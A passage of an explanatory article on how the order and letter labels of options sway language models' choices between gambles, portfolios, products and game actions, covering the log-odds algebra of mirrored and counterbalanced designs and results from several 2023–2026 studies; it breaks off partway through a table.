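# How option order and option labels change the lotteries, products and allocations that language models choose

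## What does it mean for order or labels to change a model's choice?

People now use large language models to decide which fund to buy, which product to order or how to divide a sum of money. The model's choice sometimes depends on the order in which the prompt lists the options, or on the letters that name them, although neither affects what the options are worth. Suppose a prompt offers 50 dollars for certain as option A and a 50 percent chance of 110 dollars, otherwise nothing, as option B, and the model answers "A". In a new session, the prompt lists the gamble first, as A, and the certain 50 dollars second, as B. The model answers "A" again, so it has switched from the certain 50 dollars to the gamble.

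The two answers are the same letter, but they contradict each other, because the first ranks a certain 50 dollars above the gamble and the second ranks the gamble above the 50 dollars. A cautious person would answer A and then B, and a bold person would answer B and then A. Either would be consistent. Only someone who valued the options exactly equally could choose the same letter twice without contradiction, and if they tossed a coin to break the tie, they would do so about half the time. A model that chooses the same letter on nearly every swapped pair is responding to something other than the money.

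Both options can be coherent choices, so arithmetic alone does not settle which one the model should have taken. The gamble has the higher expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities: half of 110 dollars is 55. A risk-neutral chooser, who looks only at expected value, takes the gamble, but most people do not choose this way. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, describe a choice between 800 dollars for sure and an 85 percent chance of 1,000 dollars. The gamble is worth 850 dollars on average, yet a large majority take the 800. This preference for a sure sum over a gamble with an equal or higher expected value is called risk aversion. The usual explanation goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that each further dollar adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. If satisfaction grew with the square root of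 the sum, for instance, 50 certain dollars would be worth about 7.1 units and the even chance of 110 dollars about 5.2, so the person would take the sure money.

### How a model arrives at a letter

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who measured the risk attitudes of twelve models, write the standard rule for this step as

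P(i) = exp(u(i) / τ) / Σ exp(u(j) / τ)

where u(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Near zero, the token with the highest score practically always wins. At very high temperatures every token becomes about equally likely.

When the model chooses between two answer letters, the log-odds of A against B equal the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so zero means an even choice. At a temperature of 1, if the model outputs only the two letters, it answers "A" about 73% of the time when A's score is one point higher and about 88% when it is two points higher. If the choice depended only on the money, swapping the options would change the log-odds for A from plus one to minus one.

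A single reply therefore gives a rough reading at best. Near temperature zero it doesn't show how close the choice was, and at higher temperatures it may be due to chance. Researchers can read the scores directly in open-weight models, whose developers publish the internals. With closed models they usually have to repeat the question and count the answers. Buchanan and Foster, for example, sent each menu 20 to 50 times to the OpenAI and Anthropic models in their sample.

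Most of these experiments use a forced choice, in which the model must name one option from a menu. The economists Buchanan and Foster describe two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns scatter), ask for "A or B only", and end the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be the letter. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu. The format also leaves the model no room to work anything out, and Buchanan and Foster present their results as a model's default before it reasons. A reasoning model first writes out a long working text, so its final letter depends on that text as well as on the menu.

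### Slot, label and content

Each option in such a prompt has a slot, which is its place in the list. It also has a label, such as A, 2 or Left, which the model must output to pick it. Its content is what a sensible chooser would compare, such as payoffs, probabilities, a price or a rating. In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so swapping the contents of the two options cannot reveal whether a model favours the first slot or the letter A. Putting B first separates the two effects, as the opening case shows when written in all four possible ways.

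| First line | Second line | Result if the model always takes the first line | Result if the model always takes "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure 50 dollars | B: gamble | sure 50 dollars | sure 50 dollars |
| A: gamble | B: sure 50 dollars | gamble | gamble |
| B: sure 50 dollars | A: gamble | sure 50 dollars | gamble |
| B: gamble | A: sure 50 dollars | gamble | sure 50 dollars |

A model that chooses only by the payoffs gives the same result in every row. A counterbalanced design shows every option equally often in each position and under each label. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studies a game in which one player wants the two players' choices to match and the other wants them to differ. It goes beyond counterbalancing by labeling the actions with pairs of letters that have no natural first and second (J and F, K and Q, W and Z). Each pair appears with both assignments of letters to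 actions and in both listing orders, which makes twelve versions of one question.

Counting changes also requires care, because a model can give the same letter each time while choosing different options. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count a change whenever the chosen content differs between orderings. Under their definition, a model that answers "A" to every arrangement of a question has changed its choice each time. If its preferred option moves from "A" to "B" and its answer follows, they count no change.

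The order of the options also differs from the order of the questions. When a prompt contains several questions, or a conversation continues, earlier questions and answers stay in the text the model reads and can affect later answers, however each menu is laid out. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by sending every query in a separate session. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, vary option order and question grouping independently. They offer an even chance of 20 units of a play currency against a sure amount that ranges from 5 to 15 units, ask each version 50 times, and estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is indifferent. One comparison varies whether the sure amount or the gamble comes first. Another varies whether all eleven questions share one prompt or each has its own.

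Changing which option came first moved the certainty equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 0.95 units, nearly a tenth of the gamble's expected value of 10, but did not move it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or xAI's Grok 4.6. Asking the questions together instead of separately changed it by 1.46 units for Opus 5 and made no difference for the other three. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the more stable model, but a larger number on their measure means less stability. These results all come from one base question with even odds, so the other three models might still be affected on other gambles.

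### Why economists read a choice as a preference

Preferences can't be observed directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring them from behaviour. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals that the shopper ranks the first at least as high. Buchanan and Foster treat the model's token in the same way, because a person who lets a model allocate money is delegating a tradeoff as well as a calculation. When higher returns come with more risk, the instruction "invest this" leaves the balance between them open, so it will depend on the model's own attitude to risk. On their account, a model can reason well and still have no stable attitude to risk.

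We can infer a preference from a choice only if the way the options are described does not affect the choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this condition invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Theorists have disputed at length some of the four principles that they place beneath the standard theory of risky choice, but all accept invariance. Most theories do not state it, but they treat a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities, which does not include the gamble's position among the options. Hence no scale of value, however risk-averse or risk-seeking, can put the 50 dollars strictly above the gamble in one listing and strictly below it in the other.

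People break this rule too. In a well-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told respondents that a disease would kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes to fight it. When the safe programme was described as one in which "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When it was described as one in which "400 people will die", 22 percent did. The two wordings arguably suggest different things, which could justify the different choices. Changing a choice because two gambles were swapped can't be justified this way, because the description of each gamble stays the same.

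A model's answer can also change for good reason. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability under changes that leave the task the same from consistency across different kinds of task, and they regard only stability as plainly desirable. A model may have good reason to take fewer risks with a pension than with play money. Order can also carry information. A search engine lists the results it ranks as most relevant first, so a chooser who knows this may sensibly favour the top results. The order of two gambles with stated payoffs carries no such information when the experimenter picked it at random.

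### Multiple-choice tests in 2023 and since

The effect drew wide attention through multiple-choice tests rather than gambles. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave five sets of test questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, and rearranged the answers. In one example, GPT-4 changed its answer from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when the options moved. They found that someone who knew the correct answers could reorder the options to create a gap of about 13 to 75 percentage points between a model's best and worst scores. Even on a logic task where GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent, such reordering could lower the score by 8.1 points or raise it by 5.0. A random shuffle would move scores far less. They conjectured that order changes an answer only when the model is unsure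 between its leading candidates and some placements favour one of them. Adding worked examples to the prompt did little to reduce the effect.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models to see whether they favoured some options because of the letter or the place. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 percent on the original test, 68.2 when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2 when every one was moved to D. With the answers at A, it overtook OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which led it by 14 points on the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy became much more even across options when the researchers removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer, but shuffling the letters made little difference. They concluded that a built-in preference for particular letters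 was one primary cause, and that place had a smaller effect that varied by model and task.

Results on later models are mixed. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options of the American law school admission test and found no significant change in accuracy for eight reasoning models. Before any shuffling, the six frontier models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly, and the two small ones less than 64 percent. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, because changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports larger effects for reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer mostly shifted scores by more than five points.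 The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the difference. Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers far less often, and that most changes occurred on questions where the two leading options were close in probability. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) similarly found, with 20 options per question, that order mostly affected which of its few highest-ranked options a model chose.

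All of these questions have a correct answer, so a model that is swayed by option order loses marks. Some choices between gambles also have a correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky offered 86 respondents two gambles. The first had a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760, and the second had the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750. All 86 chose the second, which is better in every respect. The choice between a certain $50 and the even chance of $110 has no correct answer. Either reply looks reasonable alone, so the effect of order appears only when someone repeats the question with the options swapped.

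A model can avoid the contradiction by treating the choice as if it had a correct answer. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are steadier because they more often pick the option with the higher expected value. This rule selects the 110-dollar gamble in either order. If the certain sum rises from 50 to 55 dollars, the two options have the same expected value, and the model has to choose between them on some other basis.

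## How does showing every pair twice expose the bias?

When two gambles have the same expected value, a model's choice may come from its attitude to risk or from the order of the options. One answer can't show which, but a second answer with the options swapped can, because the swap moves the model's preferred gamble to the other position and leaves any preference for a position unchanged.

Call the options X and Y. Suppose the model prefers X, and let d be the log-odds that this preference gives X over Y. Let b be the log-odds that an option gains by standing first, as option A, whatever it contains. When X comes first, both numbers favour the answer "A":

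log-odds of "A" with X first = d + b

When Y comes first, the preference for X counts against "A", but the gain from first place still counts for it:

log-odds of "A" with Y first = −d + b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2d, and adding them gives 2b, so half the difference is the preference d and half the sum is the position premium b. A positive premium favours the option shown first, and a negative one favours the option shown second.

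If d = 0.5 and b = 1.4, the log-odds of "A" are 1.9 with X first and 0.9 with Y first. A log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), so the model answers "A" 87 percent of the time in the first listing and 71 percent in the second. In the second listing "A" means Y, so the model chooses X only 29 percent of the time. Without a position premium, it would choose X 62 percent of the time in either listing. An experimenter who knows only the 87 and 71 percent can recover d and b. The logarithm of 87/13 is 1.9 and the logarithm of 71/29 is 0.9, so d is half their difference, 0.5, and b is half their sum, 1.4.

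Buchanan and Foster use this correction throughout their portfolio experiments. With open-weight models, each listing takes a single pass. Their main sample for these models contains 680 pairs of portfolios and the mirrored version of each. They estimate risk attitudes from the half-differences and use the half-sums to map the bias across the menus.

The algebra works only if first place is worth the same in both listings. If it is worth b₁ to X and b₂ to Y, half the difference is d + (b₁ − b₂)/2, and two measurements cannot determine the three unknowns d, b₁ and b₂. If a model favours first place more strongly when the safe option is there, the corrected estimate will overstate its preference for safety.

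The premium can differ from pair to pair without causing a problem, since each pair yields its own b, and in practice it does differ. For Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model, Buchanan and Foster estimate an average premium of +0.30 on the menus in their main sample and about −0.99 on menus drawn at random from the same grid of portfolios. Because the model favors the first option on one set and the second on the other, a single premium for a model depends as much on the menus as on the model.

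### Why the pooled percentage misleads

Counting how often X wins across both orders is simpler than working with log-odds. In the example, X wins 58 percent of the time, the average of 87 and 29, which is four points below the 62 percent it would win without a premium. The shortfall arises because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep near 50 percent and flat near 0 and 100. First place raises X from 62 to 87 percent, a gain of 25 points, and second place lowers it to 29, a loss of 33. The two shifts are equal in log-odds but not in percentage points, so they don't cancel in the average.

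As long as the premium is the same in both orders, the pooled share stays on the correct side of one half, but it moves closer to one half as the premium grows. With a preference of 0.5 and a premium of 5, the model chooses X 99.6 percent of the time when X is first and 1.1 percent when it is second, so the pooled share is 50.3 percent. Converting the pooled shares back into log-odds gives a preference of 0.32 in the earlier case and 0.01 in this one, although the model's actual preference is 0.5 in both.

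A model that always takes the first option has a pooled share of exactly 50 percent for every pair, and so does a model that finds every pair equally good. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, met this problem when they asked models to recommend one of two matched products and added a selling line, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B took the first product in about 97 percent of trials. The researchers left Llama out of their comparisons between models because they could not tell from a pooled share near one half how the selling lines affected it.

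The same difficulty appears when the result is a price. Buecheler and colleagues raise the price of the product with the selling line until the model chooses it only half the time. For the "few left" line on headphones, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached that point at a premium of 6.1 percent when the product came first and 0.9 percent when it came second. The midpoint of these premiums is 3.5 percent, but when choices from both orders are pooled, the model chooses the product half the time at a premium of 1.6 percent. At that premium, the choice rate in one order is as far above one half as the rate in the other order is below it. This need not happen at the midpoint if the choice rate falls faster with price in one order than in the other.

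Still, if a shop shuffles its listings, the pooled share is the rate at which the model will recommend the product. Buecheler and colleagues interpret their prices this way, as a summary of behaviour under a balanced order rather than a preference unaffected by position.

### Separating the slot from the letter

Because the first option is normally also option A, the premium b is the sum of s, the log-odds that an option gains from the first slot, and l, the log-odds that it gains from the letter A. Mirrored pairs measure only this sum. A model with s = 1.4 and l = 0 gives the same answers in both orders as a model with s = 0 and l = 1.4, so repeating the two prompts cannot distinguish them.

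When half of the lists start with B, the letter no longer shows an option's position, so the log-odds of choosing X are easier to follow than the log-odds of answering "A". The table uses d = 0.5 and splits the premium of 1.4 in three ways.

| Layout | Log-odds of choosing X | X's share if the slot causes it all | If the letter causes it all | If each causes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. X first as A, Y second as B | d + s + l | 87% | 87% | 87% |
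| 2. Y first as A, X second as B | d − s − l | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 3. X first as B, Y second as A | d + s − l | 87% | 29% | 62% |
| 4. Y first as B, X second as A | d − s + l | 29% | 87% | 62% |

The first two rows are the ordinary mirrored pair, and they are identical in all three cases. Only the last two rows differ. Writing L1 to L4 for the log-odds in the four rows, the three quantities are:

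d = (L1 + L2 + L3 + L4) / 4

s = (L1 − L2 + L3 − L4) / 4

l = (L1 − L2 − L3 + L4) / 4

The formula for s compares the layouts where X comes first with those where it comes second. The formula for l compares the layouts where X is labelled A with those where it is labelled B.

A list that starts with B is unusual, which can distort the result. Suppose the letter has no effect, but the first slot is worth 1.4 in lists that run from A to B and only 0.6 in lists that run from B to A. The formulas then give s = 1.0 and l = 0.4, which looks like a preference for the letter A. Letters without a natural order, such as the J and F used in *Do Language Models Mix?*, avoid this problem, provided that each letter is also used for each option.

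A design can have four versions of each question and still not separate the effect of the slot from the effect of the label. Buecheler and colleagues also use four versions, crossing which product gets the selling line with which slot that product takes. This removes any advantage that one product has over the other, but the model answers "Left" or "Right", and each word always refers to the same slot. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly chosen tokens and found no meaningful difference, which weighs against a special role for those two letters. In their mirrored menus, however, label and slot still change together.

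Longer lists need more versions. Three options have six possible orders, four have 24, and n options have n × (n − 1) × ... × 1. Each question in *Consider, Then Choose* has 20 options, which can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Showing the list forwards and backwards is not enough even with three options, because the middle one stays in the middle.

Rotating the list (XYZ, YZX, ZXY) takes fewer prompts than showing every order, and n versions put every option in every slot once. If each slot gives every option the same advantage, the slot effects cancel when the log-odds are averaged. But rotation does not balance neighbours. X comes directly before Y in two of the three lists, and Y never comes directly before X, so a model that compares each option with the one above it could still favour one of them. Buchanan and Foster average over all six orders when they fine-tune a model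 on menus of three portfolios.

Separating the effect of letters from the effect of slots requires even more versions. Three options can be ordered and lettered in 36 ways, and four options in 576. Combining each rotation of the list with each rotation of the letters needs only nine versions for three options and 16 for four, and it still shows each option once in every slot under every letter.

### Measures of the effect

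The position premium b measures how strongly the model favors an option because of its position. Other measures describe how this changes its choices, and they also depend on how much the model prefers one option to the other. The table keeps the premium at 1.4 and varies only the model's preference for X.

| Preference for X (d) | X's share when first | X's share when second | Pooled share | Share with no premium | Favours the same slot in both orders? | Order consistency |
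|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 29% | 58% | 62% | yes | 0.42 |
| 2 | 97% | 65% | 81% | 88% | no | 0.68 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | no | 0.99 |

The position-determined rate, which Buchanan and Foster report, counts the pairs in which the model picks the same slot both times:

position-determined rate = (mirrored pairs with the same slot chosen in both orders) / (all mirrored pairs)

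A model favours the same slot in both orders exactly when b is larger than d in absolute value. This happens in the first two rows of the table, while in the last two the preference is strong enough to override the premium. The rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs the experimenter includes. Buchanan and Foster report it separately for dominance menus (one portfolio is better in every respect), tradeoff menus (higher return comes with higher risk) and iso-utility menus (the model finds the two portfolios about equally attractive).

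Experimenters can read the favoured slot of an open-weight model directly from its scores. If they draw one reply per order instead, the two replies can name the same slot by chance. At a temperature of 1 and with d = 0.5, this happens 47 percent of the time with no premium and 66 percent of the time with the premium of 1.4. A rate of 47 percent from single replies is therefore no sign of bias, although the same rate from exact scores would be a large effect.

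Order consistency uses the size of the change as well as its direction:

order consistency = 1 − average of |X's share when first − X's share when second|

The average is over all pairs, and the vertical bars denote absolute values. A score of 1 means that order makes no difference, and 0 means that every choice flips. In the worked example the shares are 0.87 and 0.29, so the score is 0.42. With only one reply per order, each share is 0 or 1, so order consistency equals one minus the position-determined rate.

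Sampling noise also lowers this score, because dropping the signs makes chance differences add up instead of canceling. A model with d = 0.5 and no premium has a true score of 1 but would score about 0.76 on average with five replies per order. Comparing two models on order consistency is fair only if both gave the same number of replies, and even then the score mixes noise with bias.

A placebo menu removes the content from the comparison by listing the same option twice. Any preference then comes from the slot or the letter, and the log-odds of "A" equal b. Buchanan and Foster, who call the resulting score the reflexivity index, calculate it as

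placebo index = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

At a temperature of 1, the index equals 2 / (1 + exp(|b|)). An even split gives a score of 1. A premium of 1.4 gives an 80 to 20 split and a score of 0.40, which is also the order consistency in the first row of the table. The index does not show which slot gains.

A score from identical options is not a reliable estimate of the premium on real pairs. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B scored 0.0009 on the placebo menus, which corresponds to an average premium of more than 7 log-odds, but its premium averaged 1.38 on the pairs of different portfolios in the main sample. This is probably because identical descriptions give the model no other basis for choosing, so the placebo score describes an extreme case.

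Log-odds are hard to compare between models, because some models react much more sharply than others to any difference between options. Buchanan and Foster estimate this sharpness as κ, the log-odds that one extra percentage point of expected return adds when the penalty for risk stays the same. Dividing the premium by κ turns it into an amount of return:

premium in percentage points of return = b / κ

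For Qwen 3 14B, 1.383 / 0.632 is 2.2, so a portfolio shown second would need about 2.2 percentage points more expected return a year, at the same risk penalty, to be chosen as often as an otherwise equal portfolio shown first. The penalty in the formula rises with the square of the return as well as with the standard deviation, so from a starting return of 10 percent the actual increase needed would be about 2.4 points.

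Dividing by κ can reverse a ranking, because a small premium in log-odds can cost an investor more than a large one if the model barely responds to return. Llama 3.1 8B's premium of 0.172 is much smaller than Qwen 3 14B's, but Llama also responds far less to return, with a κ of 0.039. Its premium is therefore worth about 4.5 points, twice that of Qwen 3 14B.

For products the corresponding measure is the price-equivalent of Buecheler and colleagues. It is the smallest price premium, as a percentage of the base price, at which the model no longer chooses the favoured product more than half the time. They read it from the observed choices at eight prices, and check it with the formula

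log-odds of choosing the favoured product = β₀ + β₁ × g + β₂ × F

Here g is the price premium, and F is 1 when the favoured product comes first and 0 when it comes second. Moving that product from second to first place changes the log-odds by 2b, so β₂ equals 2b. Setting F to one half gives the position-neutral price, −(β₀ + β₂/2) / β₁, because it cancels the position effect as a mirrored pair does. For two identical products without a selling line, first place is worth a price difference of b divided by the model's sensitivity to price.

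Buecheler and colleagues raise prices by up to 26 percent in the main experiment. If the model still chooses the more expensive product more than half the time at the maximum increase, they can report only that its price-equivalent is above 26 percent.

### What each design shows with few trials

Full mirroring gives exact results when the scores are visible, but with closed models it needs many replies. Buecheler and colleagues send 24 requests for each pair at each price, half of them with the favoured product first. In the worked example, 12 replies per order would give estimates of d and b that each have a standard error of about 0.53, which is small enough to distinguish the premium of 1.4 from zero but not the preference of 0.5. There is also a 19 percent chance that all 12 replies with X first would be "A", which would make the estimated log-odds infinite and the half-difference for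 that pair undefined. Researchers avoid this problem by fitting one curve to many pairs, but they must then assume that the premium is about the same in all of them.

More replies on the same pair reduce the chance error for that pair but don't show how the model chooses in other pairs. Each condition in the shopping experiment has 1,152 trials but only six pairs of products. For a strong selling line about popularity, GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 12.9 percent across the six headphone pairs, but it ranged from 10.0 percent to more than 26 percent for individual pairs. Buecheler and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals may be too narrow because the trials cover so few pairs.

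Many studies draw a random order for each trial. Over many trials this gives the same pooled share as mirroring, with the same pull towards one half. The estimate is noisier, though, because chance also decides how many trials use each order. In the worked example, the sampling variance of X's pooled share is about a third smaller with an exact split than with random orders, so 24 mirrored replies give about the same precision as 37 shuffled ones.

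With five shuffled trials, one option comes first in at least four of them 38 percent of the time. The expected share of X is 75 percent if X comes first in four of the five trials, and 41 percent if it comes first in only one. Two models with identical preferences can therefore look quite different on a single question, and the pooled result does not show why. If the experimenters record the order of every trial, they can still estimate the average premium over many questions, but not the premium for each one.

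Mikaelson and colleagues randomise the order of the sure amount and the gamble in most versions of their tasks. The resulting certainty equivalents average over the two orders, so they cannot show whether order mattered. In a separate test of order, they report the distance between the certainty equivalents for the two orders. That distance is twice the premium in units of payoff, because one order raises the certainty equivalent and the other lowers it. The distance of 0.95 units for Claude Opus 5 therefore means a premium of about 0.48 units, but it doesn't show whether the premium is for first place or for last.

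Part of any such distance is due to chance. Mikaelson and colleagues found that repeated estimates for Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.31 units. If both orders are equally noisy, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the observed distance of 0.95 is a little over twice what chance would typically produce.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, randomises the option labels as well as their order. He tested 25 models on 38 economic games, most of them over ten rounds. Each trial uses a randomly drawn pair of neutral letters from a set of six pairs, such as J and F or Q and X, and a separate draw sets the order of the two actions in each round. This is a random version of the four-cell design. Drawing a pair at random does not balance the two letters within it, because that also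 requires swapping them between the actions.

Sixteen of the models played five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models played one, and Affonso lists the limited precision of their estimates as a weakness. The letters stay the same throughout a trial, so with one trial, a model's bias toward one letter affects the whole result for that combination. The bias averages out only across games and opponents.

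Pooled figures from random orders still allow some conclusions. In the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time. Because the two orders were equally common, it cannot have cooperated more than 3 percent of the time in either order, so order can have made little difference. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, but a model that always took the first action would also cooperate about half the time.

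The pattern over the rounds can help detect order bias where the total doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after the other player had defected. A model that chose by the order of the actions would not react to its opponent in this way.

Some studies keep the labels fixed. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open-weight models played 19,200 repeated games in pairs. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The letter A always stood for the cooperative action and B for the other. When players could exchange a short message before each round, the rate at which they changed their action from one round to the next fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent.

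Without messages, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action 94.4 percent of the time. A constant bias toward the letter A cannot explain this, because it would make a player stay on A. Even a player that chose at random in every round would change its action at most half the time. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid the letter just used would fit this pattern. Testing that would require showing the earlier rounds in different ways, which they did not do.

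The fixed letters matter more for what the players chose. Messages raised the share of A by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and Lorè and colleagues connect the steadier play with a shift towards both players choosing A. Because A is always the cooperative action, either more cooperation or a stronger bias towards the letter A would produce the same increase. Playing half of the games with the letters exchanged would separate the two explanations, whereas extra games under the same labels would only make the figure more precise.

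## How often does position decide which gamble a model picks?

How often position decides the choice depends mainly on how close the two options are in attractiveness. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models each pair of portfolios in both orders. The models never chose the same position both times when one portfolio was better in every respect. They did so in 14.0 percent of pairs when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42.0 percent when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. These rates come from a July 2026 preprint and describe models that answer immediately with a single letter.

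### The portfolios and the models

Buchanan and Foster combined 17 expected yearly returns, from 2 to 18 percent, with ten standard deviations, from 10 to 55 percent, to get 170 portfolios. They drew every menu from these portfolios.

The open-weight models are Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and 14B, and Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The five closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All were available in June 2026, but both GPT-4o versions date from mid-2024.

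Three sets of menus bear on position:

- The placebo menus list each of the 170 portfolios against itself.
- The estimation menus measure each model's attitude to risk. An algorithm picked 680 pairs whose differences in return and risk best separate the model's response to each, and it left out pairs in which one portfolio is better in every respect. The closed models received 400 such pairs, 20 times in each order.
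- The triad menus take three portfolios and compare them two at a time. Their first purpose was to catch cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Buchanan and Foster sorted these pairs into dominance, tradeoff and iso-utility menus, and each open-weight model saw 180 pairs of each type in both orders.

### Two copies of the same portfolio

Most of the models were far from an even split on the placebo menus. The average share of choices that go to a model's favoured letter is one minus half the placebo index.

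| Model | Placebo index | Average share of the favoured letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 87% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 96% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | over 99% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | over 99% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | over 99.9% |
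| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | over 99.9% |

The low scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models rest on only 20 replies per menu, but chance cannot explain them, because a model choosing by fair coin toss would average about 0.82 with that many replies. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

The size of the lean also depends on the prompt's wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with a compact, table-like prompt and with a prompt that replaced words such as "choose" with neutral synonyms. Ministral chose its favoured letter 96 percent of the time with the original prompt, 64 percent with the compact one and 85 percent with the neutral one. For Gemma 2, the share rose from 60 percent to 76 percent with the compact prompt and 91 percent with the neutral one. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B stayed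 above 99 percent with all three prompts. A good placebo score therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a small edit to the prompt can undo it.

### Dominance, tradeoff and iso-utility menus

A placebo menu offers the same portfolio under both letters, so a model that favors one letter loses nothing. Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that the models show the bias "only when the portfolios are exactly the same", and that it therefore has no economic consequence. The appendix table they cite contradicts this. It gives the position-determined rate for each open-weight model, with each rate based on 180 mirrored pairs.

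| Model | Dominance | Tradeoff | Iso-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 16.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0% | 9.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 14.4% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| All seven | 0% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

The pooled figures represent 0, 176 and 529 of 1,260 pairs. No pair contained the same portfolio twice, and in the tradeoff pairs the two portfolios differed in both return and risk. When a model picks the same slot in both orders of a tradeoff pair, the user's level of risk depends on which portfolio the prompt listed first. The data fit the appendix's conclusion that the bias affects choices when only a preference about risk can settle them.

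The risk to a user is smaller than these rates because a single prompt shows only one order. In every pair where position determines the choice, one order puts the portfolio the model prefers in the favoured slot, so position overrides the preference only in the other order. If the order is random, this happens in about 7 percent of single tradeoff prompts and 21 percent of single iso-utility prompts.

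The 95 percent confidence interval for the zero on dominance menus ends at 0.3 percent, but it assumes the 1,260 comparisons are independent, when they are the same 180 pairs put to seven models. For any one model, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 2 percent for 0 of 180.

The 42 percent iso-utility rate partly measures how closely the experimenters balanced the pairs. If two portfolios were worth exactly the same to a model, any premium for one slot would make it pick that slot both times, and the rate would be 100 percent. Buchanan and Foster describe the two portfolios as equal in the value implied by the model, but they also say that all models received the same menus. The same pairs can't be balanced for every model, because the models' aversion to risk differs nearly fourfold. A pair that is balanced for Ministral leaves Qwen 3 8B with a clear favourite.

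### Why the rate rises as the options get closer

Buchanan and Foster attribute the pattern to the strength of the model's preference, which they measure as the absolute log-odds that remain after the mirror correction. This content signal averaged 6.1 for the dominance pairs, 4.2 for the tradeoff pairs and 1.8 for the iso-utility pairs. A position premium of one log-odds unit is enough to overturn a preference of 0.5 but not one of 6.

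Three pairs from the grid show this for Llama 3.1 70B. The figures follow from the paper's estimates for that model, including a position premium of 0.59.

| Type | Portfolio X | Portfolio Y | Preference for X (log-odds) | X's share when first | X's share when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 12% return, 10% deviation | 5% return, 20% deviation | 1.27 | 87% | 66% |
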